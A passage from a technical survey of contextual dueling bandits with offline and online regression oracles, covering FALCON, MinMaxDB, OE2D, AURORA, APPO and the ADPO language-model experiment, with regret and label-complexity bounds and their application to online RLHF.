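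Learning over a million rounds takes about 20 fits with an offline oracle, compared with a million updates with an online one. If the learner knows $T$ in advance, it needs only about $\log\log T$ fits. For a million rounds, the schedule in *Taming the Monster Every Context* would end the first four epochs after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds, and the fifth would run to the end, so the learner would train four models.

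The proof has to deal with a mismatch between the last epoch's actions, on which the new model is accurate, and the actions that matter next, including the best one. Fix a context and let $g(a)$ be the gap that the *previous* model predicted for action $a$. Inverse-gap weighting played that action with probability $p(a)$, where $1/p(a)\le K+\gamma g(a)$. If $E$ is the new model's expected squared error on the old actions, its error on action $a$ alone satisfies

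$$|\hat y(a)-f^\star(a)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{E}{p(a)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\bigl(K+\gamma g(a)\bigr)E}\;\le\;\frac K\gamma+\frac{g(a)}2 .$$

The last step holds when $\gamma^2E\le K$, and FALCON sets $\gamma$ to make this true on average over contexts. With ten actions and $\gamma=400$, the error is at most 0.025 for the action that the previous model ranked first, and at most 0.225 for an action that it scored 0.4 lower.

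So the new model is more accurate for actions that looked good than for actions that looked bad. A slightly smaller $\gamma$ makes the fraction of $g(a)$ less than a half. Repeating the argument from one epoch to the next then shows that the estimated regret of every policy stays within about a factor of two of its true regret, plus a term of order $K/\gamma$.

### Offline oracles for duels

Saha and Schapire claim to have a dueling algorithm that uses an offline oracle and achieves near-optimal regret. The published abstract describes a "regularized min-max optimization framework" with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for continuous action spaces. Another version of the abstract, in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adds a bound of order $K\sqrt T$ on best-response regret for finite action sets under general preferences.

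*Taming the Monster Every Context* partly describes the method, crediting Saha and Schapire with merging two requirements, low predicted regret and good coverage of the alternatives, into a single constraint. MinMaxDB's program already has this form, because it bounds the predicted margin of action $i$ plus an allowance that grows as $p[i]$ shrinks. Choosing $p$ to minimise the largest such sum, with predictions from a batch fit, would be a regularised min-max program.

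#### The extra factor in K

MinMaxDB has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ for a finite class, so a $K\sqrt T$ bound is worse by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The alternative abstract describes the $K\sqrt T$ bound as "explicitly incorporating offline oracle performance". If the oracle's error multiplies it by $\sqrt{\log|F|}$, then for ten actions, a million rounds and a million functions, that bound is about 37,000 and MinMaxDB's is about 12,000, ignoring constants.

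The extra factor may come from the same mismatch as in FALCON. MinMaxDB's proof measures prediction error on the mixture of opponents the learner is currently playing. A batch fit is accurate on the last epoch's mixture, but the new mixture may favour different pairs. Treating all $K^2$ ordered pairs as unrelated actions would cover any new mixture, but would turn $\sqrt{KT}$ into $\sqrt{K^2T}=K\sqrt T$.

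#### What d can mean

Neither abstract defines $d$. *Taming the Monster Every Context* states the continuous result for linear rewards, so $d$ is presumably the number of features.

On that reading, $\sqrt{dT}$ can't be the whole regret. Zhang and colleagues, whose saturation-insensitive algorithm appeared earlier, give $d\sqrt T$ as the best possible rate for linear rewards, and as before, a lower bound for rewards also holds for duels. With 20 features and a million rounds, $d\sqrt T$ is 20,000, while $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 4,500.

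The most likely explanation is that the abstract leaves out the difficulty of the regression problem. For linear rewards with a finite class, the corresponding bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* is $\sqrt{dT\log|F|}$. A fine grid over $d$ parameters has $\log|F|$ of order $d\log T$, so the bound becomes $d\sqrt{T\log T}$, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

The published abstract also calls the guarantee the first for general contextual dueling bandits over continuous action spaces. The claim depends on the word "general", because Saha and Gopalan had already studied potentially infinite action sets in 2020, assuming that each item has an intrinsic score.

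According to the published abstract, the method significantly outperformed existing baselines in experiments. The abstract doesn't name the baselines or give figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

#### The barrier against estimating every policy's regret

FALCON's proof relies on estimating every policy's regret, and Saha and Krishnamurthy's Proposition 4 shows that a dueling learner can't do this accurately without regret that grows linearly in $T$. Neither realizability nor the extra factor in $K$ removes this limitation.

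In the proposition's example, $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, while $b$ beats $c$ by a small margin $\varepsilon$, which can take two values. If $F$ contains only the two corresponding matrices, realizability holds, but the learner needs thousands of bad duels between $b$ and $c$ to learn which matrix is correct. The extra factor in $K$ doesn't help, since $K$ is 3 and the problem is the growth with $T$.

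A successful proof therefore has to avoid that step, as MinMaxDB's does. With $\gamma=6{,}000$, the exact solution of its program plays $a$ about two thirds of the time, $c$ about one third, and $b$ in one draw out of 2,000. Over a million rounds, this produces about 330 duels between $b$ and $c$, which is enough to estimate $\varepsilon$ to within about 0.05. The guarantee that Proposition 4 rules out would require estimating it to within about 0.001. MinMaxDB still has low regret because $b$ loses so badly to $a$ that it can't beat the mixture on average.

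With batch fits, though, the mixture changes abruptly between epochs. If the next fit moved the learner to $c$ alone, $b$ would be the strongest opponent, and the training data would contain little information about it. FALCON doesn't have this problem, because the reward gap between two actions doesn't depend on what else the learner plays.

The example can't arise if preferences come from hidden rewards, because actions $a$ and $c$ tie, so they would have equal rewards and $b$ would lose to both by the same margin. The linear-reward result is therefore compatible with Proposition 4. For general preferences, a proof has to control how the mixture changes or restrict the function class. Saha and Schapire's slides qualify both the finite and the continuous results with "for special classes", so these results may rely partly on such a restriction.

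#### A simpler method with slower learning

A cruder offline method is easy to analyse for any preference matrix. The learner duels uniformly random pairs of actions for $N$ rounds and fits $\hat Y$ once. In each later round, it draws both actions from a von Neumann winner of $\hat Y$ for that round's context.

No action has a positive predicted margin over that distribution, so an opponent can only gain from prediction errors. Its gain is at most the largest error in the matrix, which is at most $K$ times the root-mean-square error over all pairs. For a finite class, the offline guarantee makes this about $K\sqrt{\log|F|/N}$ on average, up to constants. The total is of the order

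$$N+TK\sqrt{\frac{\log|F|}{N}},$$

and the best $N$ gives $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\log|F|)^{1/3}$. That is about 110,000 in the running example, three times the 37,000 for $K\sqrt{T\log|F|}$. The rate matches that of the efficient 2015 algorithms. Unlike those, this method requires realizability, but its bound is on best-response regret and it calls the oracle once.

### Large action sets and smooth regret

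All the finite-action bounds grow with $K$. With a million actions and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ is larger than $T$, so the bound guarantees nothing. No algorithm can avoid this if the actions are unrelated and only one is good, since finding it takes about $K$ trials.

One solution is to assume structure, such as linear rewards, and the other is to use a weaker benchmark. Smooth regret does this by comparing the learner with the best distribution over actions that isn't too concentrated. The designer picks a base measure $\mu$ (usually uniform) and a number $h$ between 0 and 1, and the benchmark distribution can give each action at most $1/h$ times its probability under $\mu$.

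With 1,000 actions, a uniform $\mu$ and $h=0.01$, no action can have a probability above 0.1, so the benchmark is the average reward of the ten best actions in each context. If the action is a number between 0 and 1, such as a price, $h=0.01$ means the benchmark must spread its probability over at least a hundredth of the range. With $K$ actions and $h=1/K$, the restriction disappears and smooth regret equals ordinary regret.

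The optimal rate for a finite class is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log|F|}{h}},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of actions. For $h=0.01$ it is the same as for 100 actions, or about 0.037 per round in the running example.

This is a sensible benchmark if similar actions have similar rewards, or if many actions are nearly as good as the best, but a poor one if a single action is much better than the rest. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The smooth benchmark with $h=0.01$ then averages 0.1, so a learner can match it while earning 0.9 less per round than the best action.

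### OE2D: a general exploration condition

*Taming the Monster Every Context* presents a single algorithm, Offline Estimation to Decisions (OE2D), that covers FALCON's setting, linear rewards and smooth regret. OE2D keeps FALCON's epochs and batch fits but replaces inverse-gap weighting with a more general optimization problem, based on a measure of how well data from one distribution inform the learner about another.

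Let $\Lambda$ be the set of benchmark distributions. The coverage of $\lambda\in\Lambda$ by the learner's distribution $p$ is

$$C(p,\lambda)=\max_{g,g'}\frac{\bigl(\mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[g(a)-g'(a)]\bigr)^2}{\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\bigl[(g(a)-g'(a))^2\bigr]},$$

where $g$ and $g'$ range over the reward functions that the class allows in the current context. (The paper adds a small constant to the denominator.) A small value means that two functions that agree on the learner's actions must also agree about the average reward of $\lambda$. If the actions are unrelated and the learner plays one of them 1% of the time, the value for that action is 100.

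In each round, OE2D picks the $p$ that minimises

$$\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\left(\mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[\hat y(a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat y(a)]+\frac{C(p,\lambda)}{\gamma}\right).$$

The first two terms are the learner's predicted shortfall against $\lambda$. In many problems the minimum is at most $D/\gamma$ for some number $D$, and two facts follow. The learner's own predicted regret is at most $D/\gamma$, and for every benchmark

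$$C(p,\lambda)\;\le\;D+\gamma\cdot(\text{predicted regret of }\lambda).$$

This extends FALCON's condition, $1/p(a)\le K+\gamma g(a)$, from single actions to distributions. The learner may cover a benchmark distribution poorly only to the extent that the distribution's estimated performance is poor.

For $K$ unrelated actions, $D=K$, and the solution is the exact form of inverse-gap weighting from the single-action game. For rewards linear in $d$ features of the action, with weights that may depend on the context, $D=d$. For smooth regret, $D=1/h$. With a finite class, regret is of order $\sqrt{DT\log|F|}$ up to logarithmic factors, and OE2D calls the oracle about $\log T$ times, or $\log\log T$ times if $T$ is known in advance. UCCB, an earlier method by Xu and Zeevi for general classes, also uses an offline oracle but calls it in every round.

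The theorem also holds if an adversary corrupts the observed rewards in up to $C$ rounds, but the factor $\log(|F|/\delta)$ in the bound becomes $C+\log(|F|/\delta)$. For a million functions and $\delta=0.01$, a hundred corrupted rounds raise the bound by a factor of about 2.5.

#### Solving the program

Computing coverage exactly requires searching over pairs of functions, which is hard for most classes. In the three cases above, OE2D instead uses a simple upper bound, such as $\sum_a\lambda(a)/p(a)$ for unrelated actions, which makes the program convex.

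For other classes, a general procedure starts with no probability assigned. At each step, it finds the benchmark that most violates the coverage condition and adds a little probability to it. When no violations remain, it gives the unassigned probability to the greedy choice. The proof shows that the procedure removes all violations before it has assigned all the probability.

The procedure's guarantee depends on how long a sequence of benchmarks can keep surprising the learner, a measure similar to the eluder dimension. The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic. In problems like the earlier cheating-code example, with $k$ special actions and $2^k$ ordinary ones, the measure is at least about $2^{k-2}$. But a learner that deliberately tries the special actions satisfies the condition with a value of order $\sqrt{k/\gamma}+k/\gamma$ and has regret of order $(k\log|F|)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

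Any distribution that satisfies OE2D's condition with value $V$ also bounds the decision-estimation coefficient by $V$ plus small terms, so an exploration rule built for an offline oracle also works with an online one. This explains why inverse-gap weighting appears in both SquareCB and FALCON, whose proofs otherwise look quite different.

### Offline and online oracles on the same data

*Taming the Monster Every Context* compares the smooth version of OE2D with SmoothIGW, a similar algorithm by Zhu and Mineiro that updates an online oracle in every round. The experiments use five public regression datasets, with runs of 170,000 to 5.5 million rounds. In each round, the learner sees an example's features, picks a number between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of 1 minus the distance between that number and the true value.

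Both algorithms used the same two kinds of model, a linear one and one with random nonlinear features. The researchers tuned $\gamma$ separately for each algorithm and setting on ten random orderings of the data, then measured the average reward on ten others. These are the results for $h=0.16$:

| Dataset | Offline, linear | Online, linear | Offline, nonlinear | Online, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
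| auto-price | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.932 |
| cpu-act | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.960 |
| wisconsin | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| black-friday | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| zurich | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 0.949 |

The online version does better in nine of the ten comparisons, but part of its lead does not come from the oracle. OE2D has to spread its actions over at least a fraction $h$ of the range, whereas SmoothIGW mixes in the single action it predicts to be best. Spreading actions evenly over a width of 0.16 centred on the true value gives an average error of 0.04, which limits the reward to about 0.96. At $h=0.64$ the limit falls to 0.84, and OE2D's rewards with the linear model drop to between 0.77 and 0.82, while SmoothIGW's hardly change.

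Small values of $h$ give a fairer comparison. With $h=0.01$ and the linear model, the offline version scored 0.946 against SmoothIGW's 0.959 on cpu-act, 0.855 against 0.858 on wisconsin and 0.835 against 0.836 on black-friday. Fitting in batches therefore seems to lower the score only slightly on these datasets. The offline version also learned faster at the start, when SmoothIGW's reward often dipped before recovering.

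With the nonlinear model, OE2D does clearly worse on zurich, the largest dataset, and clearly improves relative to SmoothIGW only on black-friday. These results don't support the paper's claim that the nonlinear model consistently helps OE2D and narrows the gap. None of the experiments uses a neural network or duels, so they are only indirect evidence about either.

### Versions for duels

MinMaxDB's argument extends to large action sets if the learner keeps using an online oracle. The short derivation below shows how, but it is not a published theorem.

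Fix a context, and let $e(a)$ be the error in the predicted margin of action $a$ over a random draw from $p$. For a benchmark $\lambda$, the definition of coverage and the inequality from the SquareCB proof give

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[e(a)]\;\le\;\sqrt{C(p,\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[e(a)^2]}\;\le\;\frac{C(p,\lambda)}{\gamma}+\frac\gamma4\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[e(a)^2].$$

The last expectation is at most the expected squared error on the dueling pair, because $e(a)$ is an average over opponents. The learner therefore needs a $p$ that satisfies

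$$\sum_{a,b}\lambda[a]\,\hat Y[a,b]\,p[b]+\frac{C(p,\lambda)}\gamma\;\le\;\frac D\gamma\qquad\text{for every }\lambda\in\Lambda .$$

The upper bounds that OE2D substitutes for coverage are convex in $p$ and linear in $\lambda$, so the minimax argument for MinMaxDB applies here too. When the learner copies $\lambda$, the margin is zero and the coverage bound is at most $D$. Adding up the rounds and choosing the best $\gamma$ bounds the expected regret against the strongest benchmark in each round:

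$$\sum_{t=1}^T\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\,(\text{margin of }\lambda\text{ over the learner})\;\le\;\sqrt{D\,T\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)} .$$

With $D=K$, this is the bound for MinMaxDB when it solves its program exactly. With $D=1/h$, it bounds a smooth version of best-response regret and allows circular preferences. With $D=d$, it applies when an action's margin over any fixed opponent is linear in $d$ features of that action.

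If margins are differences of linear rewards, the online oracle's regret is of order $d\log(T/d)$. With 20 features (one of them constant) and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.066 per round for any number of actions, ignoring the constant in the oracle's regret. The version with $D=K$ gives 0.46 per round for 1,000 actions. The first bound grows as $d\sqrt T$ up to a logarithmic factor, which supports reading Saha and Schapire's $\sqrt{dT}$ as a bound that leaves out the regression error.

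The table lists which tools have a version for duels. The regret rates omit logarithmic factors other than $\log|F|$.

| Tool | Oracle | Calls | Regret with rewards | Version for duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SquareCB | Online | $T$ | $\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$ | MinMaxDB, same rate |
| FALCON | Offline | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert F\rvert}$ | Saha and Schapire, $K\sqrt T$ |
| FALCON, linear rewards | Offline | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{dT\log\lvert F\rvert}$ | Saha and Schapire, $\sqrt{dT}$ |
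| SmoothIGW | Online | $T$ | $\sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)/h}$ | Only the derivation above |
| OE2D, smooth regret | Offline | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{T\log\lvert F\rvert/h}$ | None published |
| OE2D, general classes | Offline | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{DT\log\lvert F\rvert}$ | None published |

*Taming the Monster Every Context* lists RLHF among the possible extensions of OE2D. An extension to general preferences would have to handle mixtures that change between epochs, as in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$. The extension looks easier with hidden rewards, because an action's shortfall doesn't depend on its opponent.

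Large action sets also make computation difficult. $K$ no longer appears in the smooth and linear bounds, but the program still uses a prediction for every pair of actions unless the learner assumes hidden rewards. If the action space is continuous, the learner also needs a grid or a sample of candidate actions before solving the program.

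## Asking for fewer comparisons

MinMaxDB uses a verdict in every round, which is expensive when an annotator has to supply it. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues point out in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, the published version of their 2023 paper, that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. In the running example of ten actions and a million functions, MinMaxDB's regret bound after 30,000 rounds is still 0.21 per round. The number of labels a learner requests, called its query complexity, is therefore worth bounding separately from the number of rounds.

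### Skipping duels between identical actions

The learner can ask for fewer comparisons without a new algorithm by skipping the label whenever MinMaxDB draws the same action twice. This happens often, and the learner loses nothing by skipping these labels.

This can save a lot if every context has a best action that beats each alternative by a margin of at least $\Delta$. A duel between two different actions includes at least one inferior action, so it adds at least $\Delta/2$ to the regret. The expected number of such duels is therefore at most

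$$\frac{2}{\Delta}\,\text{BR-Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{2}{\Delta}\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)} .$$

This is a short corollary of MinMaxDB's theorem, not a published result. With $\Delta=0.2$ and a million rounds, the running example needs at most 370,000 labels. This number grows as $\sqrt T$, so the learner never stops requesting labels entirely.

### AURORA

Sekhari and colleagues designed AURORA to stop. It assumes that every function in $F$ is transitive, so each function ranks some action first in every context. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

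1. It keeps the functions in $F$ that are close to the oracle's past predictions. If $\hat y_s$ was the oracle's prediction for the duel in round $s$, a function $f$ stays if
$$\sum_{\text{labelled rounds } s<t}\bigl(f(x_s)[a_s,b_s]-\hat y_s\bigr)^2\le\beta .$$
2. It lists the candidates, which are the actions that at least one remaining function ranks first in the current context.
3. If there is only one candidate, it plays that action twice, requests no label and leaves the oracle unchanged.
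4. Otherwise, it computes the width $w_t$, the largest disagreement between two remaining functions about any pair of candidates.
5. It adds up the widths from earlier labelled rounds. While the total is below $\sqrt{KT/\beta}$, it draws both actions uniformly from the candidates. Once the total reaches that threshold, it draws them from a solution to MinMaxDB's program for the candidates, with $\gamma=\sqrt{KT/\beta}$.
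6. It requests the label and passes the result to the oracle.

The total width is a conservative estimate of the regret so far. As long as it is small, AURORA can sample uniformly, which gathers information quickly.

The threshold $\beta$ has to be large enough that the true function $f^\star$ survives step 1 throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\Upsilon$ is the bound on the oracle's regret and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function, the paper sets

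$$\beta=\frac{4\Upsilon}{\alpha}+\frac{16+24\alpha}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{4\log T}{\delta}.$$

For square loss, the link function has slope 1/2 and the paper's loss is a quarter of the usual one, so this becomes $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+112\log(4\log T/\delta)$. With $\delta=0.01$, the running example has $\beta\approx1{,}020$. (The paper uses $\alpha=1/4$, which is valid but roughly triples $\beta$.)

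#### The guarantees

The main theorem assumes that each context has a unique best action with a margin of at least $\Delta$ over every other action. AURORA doesn't need to know $\Delta$. Let $d$ be the eluder dimension of $F$ at scale $\Delta$. The earlier version of the paper by Sekhari and colleagues gives the constants, each bound holding with high probability:

$$\text{Regret}\le\min\left\{68\sqrt{KT\beta}\,\log\frac4\delta,\;\;3808\,\frac{K^2\beta^2d}{\Delta}\log^2\frac{4}{\delta\Delta}\right\},$$

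$$\text{Queries}\le\min\left\{T,\;\;3136\,\frac{K^3\beta^3d^2}{\Delta^2}\log^2\frac{2}{\delta\Delta}\right\}.$$

Regret here is the sum of both actions' shortfalls, not their average. Without the factors of $K$, $\beta$ and the logarithms, the bounds are $\min(\sqrt T,\,d/\Delta)$ for regret and $\min(T,\,d^2/\Delta^2)$ for queries. With $d=20$, $\Delta=0.2$ and a million rounds, these simplified bounds give a regret of 100 with 10,000 queries (1% of the rounds), though the omitted factors are not negligible.

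### Why the questions run out

The proof depends on step 1 not eliminating $f^\star$. The true best action $a^\star$ is then always a candidate, so if only one candidate remains, playing it adds no regret.

If several candidates remain, the width $w_t$ bounds how much worse than $a^\star$ any of them can be. For each candidate $a$, some surviving function $f$ ranks $a$ first, so under $f$ the margin of $a^\star$ over $a$ is at most zero. The true margin is therefore at most the difference between $f^\star$ and $f$, which is at most $w_t$. Similarly, a surviving function that ranks a wrong action first must differ from $f^\star$ by at least $\Delta$ on that action, so every labelled round has $w_t\ge\Delta$.

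Disagreements this large can't continue indefinitely. Two surviving functions are both close to the oracle's past predictions, so their squared differences on past duels add up to at most $4\beta$. If they disagree by more than $\Delta$ about a duel that resembles a group of earlier ones, they must already have used up $\Delta^2$ of that allowance on the group. The eluder dimension limits how many duels can fail to resemble earlier ones, and the total number of duels with disagreement above $\Delta$ is at most

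$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\Delta^2}+1\right)d .$$

This counts the pairs that duelled, whereas $w_t$ concerns the pair with the most disagreement. Uniform sampling picks that pair with probability at least $1/K^2$, so if AURORA samples uniformly throughout, it requests at most about $10K^2\beta d/\Delta^2$ labels.

The theorem has larger powers because AURORA may switch to MinMaxDB's program. The proof shows that a switch can happen only if $T$ is smaller than the second expression in the query bound. In that case, the proof counts every round as a query, so the theorem doesn't limit a run that switches to fewer than $T$ queries. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved.

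#### Lower bounds

Some dependence on $1/\Delta^2$ is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ must, on some problem with $\Delta=\sqrt{K/T}$, request order $K/\Delta^2$ labels, a constant fraction of all rounds. Their proof again uses the fact that a dueling algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem. AURORA's dependence on $K$ is probably larger than necessary. With no context and $d$ at most $K$, its regret bound is of order $K^3/\Delta$, compared with $K/\Delta$ for the best dueling algorithms.

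A second lower bound applies to algorithms whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$. The proof shows that, on some problem with margin $\Delta$, they need on the order of $K\log T/\Delta^2$ labels in long runs. So a learner can't safely stop requesting labels permanently. AURORA can nearly stop because it allows a fixed probability $\delta$ of failure. If it fails, it might settle on a wrong action and never receive the label that would correct it. A designer worried about this could keep requesting a few labels at random.

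### When querying stops

For ten actions, $d=20$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the query bound falls below $T$ only in runs of more than $10^{21}$ rounds. In a run that long, the bound for uniform sampling is about 600 million labels. In a run of a million rounds, the threshold for switching is only 99, and since widths can be as large as 2, AURORA could switch after as few as 50 labels.

AURORA may still save comparisons in a shorter run. In a simple case, we can calculate when it stops asking for them. Suppose there is one context and two actions, the only unknown is the margin $\Delta$ by which the better action wins, and the oracle already predicts that margin correctly. The eluder dimension is 1, and $\beta$ is about 1,000 for a small class of possible margins. After $n$ duels between the two actions, a function that makes them equal has a total squared difference of $n\Delta^2$ from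 the predictions, and any function that favours the wrong action has a larger one. AURORA drops all the functions that favour the wrong action once $n\Delta^2$ exceeds $\beta$, so it needs about $\beta/\Delta^2$ duels before it stops asking.

In a million-round run with these numbers, AURORA switches to the program after 23 labels, and $\gamma$ is about 45. The table assumes that it then uses the exact solution:

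| Margin $\Delta$ | Duels needed between different actions | Labels requested before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.2 | 25,000 | 86,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 400,000 | 860,000 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 million | Doesn't stop |

The last column is larger because AURORA also requests labels for duels between an action and itself. If it skipped those duels, it would need only as many labels as the middle column shows.

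Even 25,000 is very conservative. About 130 duels are enough to tell a margin of 0.2 from a margin of −0.2 with a 1% chance of error. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 112 in $\beta$, which makes the proof work but probably isn't necessary. A practitioner would have to tune $\beta$, which could save many labels but would lose the guarantee. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work.

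### Objections to AURORA

AURORA's most basic limitation is that it relies on transitive preferences. MinMaxDB can handle circular preferences by mixing actions, but AURORA can't form its list of candidates if a function ranks no action first. This matters when users disagree, because their combined preferences can be circular.

The margin can also be tiny, or zero if two actions are equally good. Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the case where only some contexts have a small margin. If $T_\epsilon$ is the number of rounds with a margin of at most $\epsilon$, the query bound is, up to logarithms,

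$$\min\left\{T,\;\min_{\epsilon>0}\left(\frac{T_\epsilon^2\,\beta}{K}+\frac{K^3\beta^3d_\epsilon^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right\},$$

where $d_\epsilon$ is the eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon$. The square on $T_\epsilon$ makes this much less forgiving than it looks. In the running example, the first term alone exceeds a million once about 100 of the million rounds have a small margin.

To ask for fewer comparisons on near-ties, the learner could stop asking about a context when the width falls below some tolerance, such as 0.02, and play any candidate. By the argument above, that candidate would fall short of the best action by at most 0.02.

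Neural networks can have an enormous eluder dimension, so the set of candidates may never shrink to one. Sekhari and colleagues believe that if contexts are random instead of adversarial, the disagreement coefficient, which is usually smaller, could replace the eluder dimension, and an offline oracle could replace the online one.

#### Computing the candidates

AURORA also has to maintain the set of surviving functions, and an oracle that only makes predictions doesn't provide that set. For linear functions, the set is an ellipsoid. Sekhari and colleagues state that in each round the learner can then find the candidates and the width in time roughly proportional to the number of features times $K$.

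For other convex classes, the learner can check whether action $a$ is a candidate by solving an optimisation problem. It looks for a function that satisfies the condition in step 1 and under which $a$ beats every other action, alternating between weighted regression and gradient steps. In principle, it has to do this for each action in every round.

Requiring a convex class of preference functions can conflict with requiring transitivity, because the average of two transitive preference functions can contain a cycle. Modeling preferences as differences of rewards avoids this if the class of reward functions is convex. Neural networks don't form a convex class, whether they represent preferences or rewards.

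### Imitation learning

Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to tasks with $H$ steps, in which each action affects the next situation. Their algorithm, AURORAE, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each step. An expert compares two actions by the total reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards, and the learner carries out one of the two at random. The regret and query bounds are $H$ times larger, but the regret bound also subtracts a term for how much the expert could gain by choosing better actions. The learner can therefore outperform an expert who acts suboptimally but compares actions well. DAgger, a standard method that copies the expert's actions, has no such guarantee. Earlier methods with one also need the expert's actions and a reward signal.

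### APPO: linear rewards and many actions

AURORA's query bound contains $K^3$, so it is useless when the actions are all the possible responses of a language model. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove this factor by assuming that rewards are linear in $d$ known features. Their algorithm, APPO, does the following in each round:

1. It fits the reward weights to the labelled duels and draws an opponent uniformly from all the actions.
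2. It estimates how much each action's reward exceeds the opponent's, adding a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total.
3. If the labelled data already determine the difference between the two actions to within a threshold $\Gamma$, it plays the pair without a label and changes nothing.
4. Otherwise, it redraws the first action from its current policy, requests a label, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

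The bonus is $\beta$ times the uncertainty, where $\beta$ is now a confidence radius. With high probability, the bonus makes every estimate at least as high as the true value. When APPO skips the label, the chosen action's estimate exceeds its true value by at most $2\beta\Gamma$. Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ so that $2\beta\Gamma<\Delta$, which puts the chosen action less than $\Delta$ below the best. Since every inferior action is at least $\Delta$ below the best, the chosen action must be a best action.

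Each label reduces the uncertainty in some direction of the feature space, so the algorithm requests at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels, up to a logarithmic factor. With the required $\Gamma$, this gives the main bound of $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, with regret of order $d^2/\Delta$. Neither bound grows with $T$, and both depend on the number of actions only through logarithmic factors.

However, the main bound leaves out the slope of the link function. The required $\Gamma$ is proportional to that slope, so the number of labels also has a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope. This factor is about 26 if reward gaps are at most 1, but about 500 million if they can reach 10, where preference probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

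APPO also requires $\Delta$ as an input, or a suitable value found by trial and error, and its regret is measured only on the first action. Ji and colleagues justify this by saying that users pick the response they prefer. But the second action is uniformly random in every round, even after learning has finished, so the combined regret of both actions would usually grow linearly in $T$.

### ADPO: an experiment with a language model

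Ji and colleagues also tested a practical method, ADPO, based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of responses, ADPO computes the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to them. If the difference is below a threshold, it requests a label. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The paper's formula has the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and label counts match this description.)

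They started from a version of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and used a dataset of about 62,000 prompts with two responses each. They then measured accuracy on six public benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics:

| Training | Labels | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 58.28 | 40.36 | 76.40 | 27.90 | 80.72 | 60.10 | 57.29 |
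| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 60.24 | 41.41 | 77.27 | 30.17 | 82.28 | 60.23 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 60.58 | 41.88 | 77.19 | 29.72 | 82.34 | 60.22 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 61.26 | 45.52 | 76.64 | 28.51 | 83.21 | 58.89 | 59.01 |

ADPO has the highest average score with about half the labels, but this is limited evidence that choosing which comparisons to label helps. DPO had reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so stopping DPO early would have saved nearly as many. ADPO's lead also depends on TruthfulQA, because DPO with all the data is ahead by 0.3 points on average on the other five benchmarks.

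The pseudo-labels seem to explain most of the difference. When the researchers left them out and trained only on the pairs ADPO selected for labelling, the average score was 58.44 to 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly worse than ordinary DPO with 35,700. Relying too heavily on pseudo-labels also hurt performance. With a lower threshold, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, fell to 20.39, well below the 27.90 before preference training.

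The theory behind APPO doesn't cover ADPO, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and the two methods measure uncertainty differently. APPO requests a label when it has little data about a comparison, while ADPO requests one when the model predicts a close result. If two responses are equally good, ADPO may keep requesting labels for similar pairs however many it has seen. And if the model is confident but wrong about an unfamiliar pair, ADPO trains on that wrong prediction instead of requesting a label.

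## Applying the reductions to online RLHF with language models

Online RLHF collects comparisons while a language model trains, using responses that the model has just produced. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, treat each comparison as one round of a contextual bandit with preference feedback. The prompt is the context, a response is an action, and the annotator supplies the verdict. The rest of a regression reduction carries over in the same way:

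| Dueling bandit | Online RLHF |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Action | Complete response |
| Duel | An annotator's choice between two responses |
| Regression oracle | Training of a reward model or preference model |
| Sampling rule | Choice of which two responses to compare |

A reward model scores each response separately, which rules out cycles. A preference model reads both responses together and can represent them.

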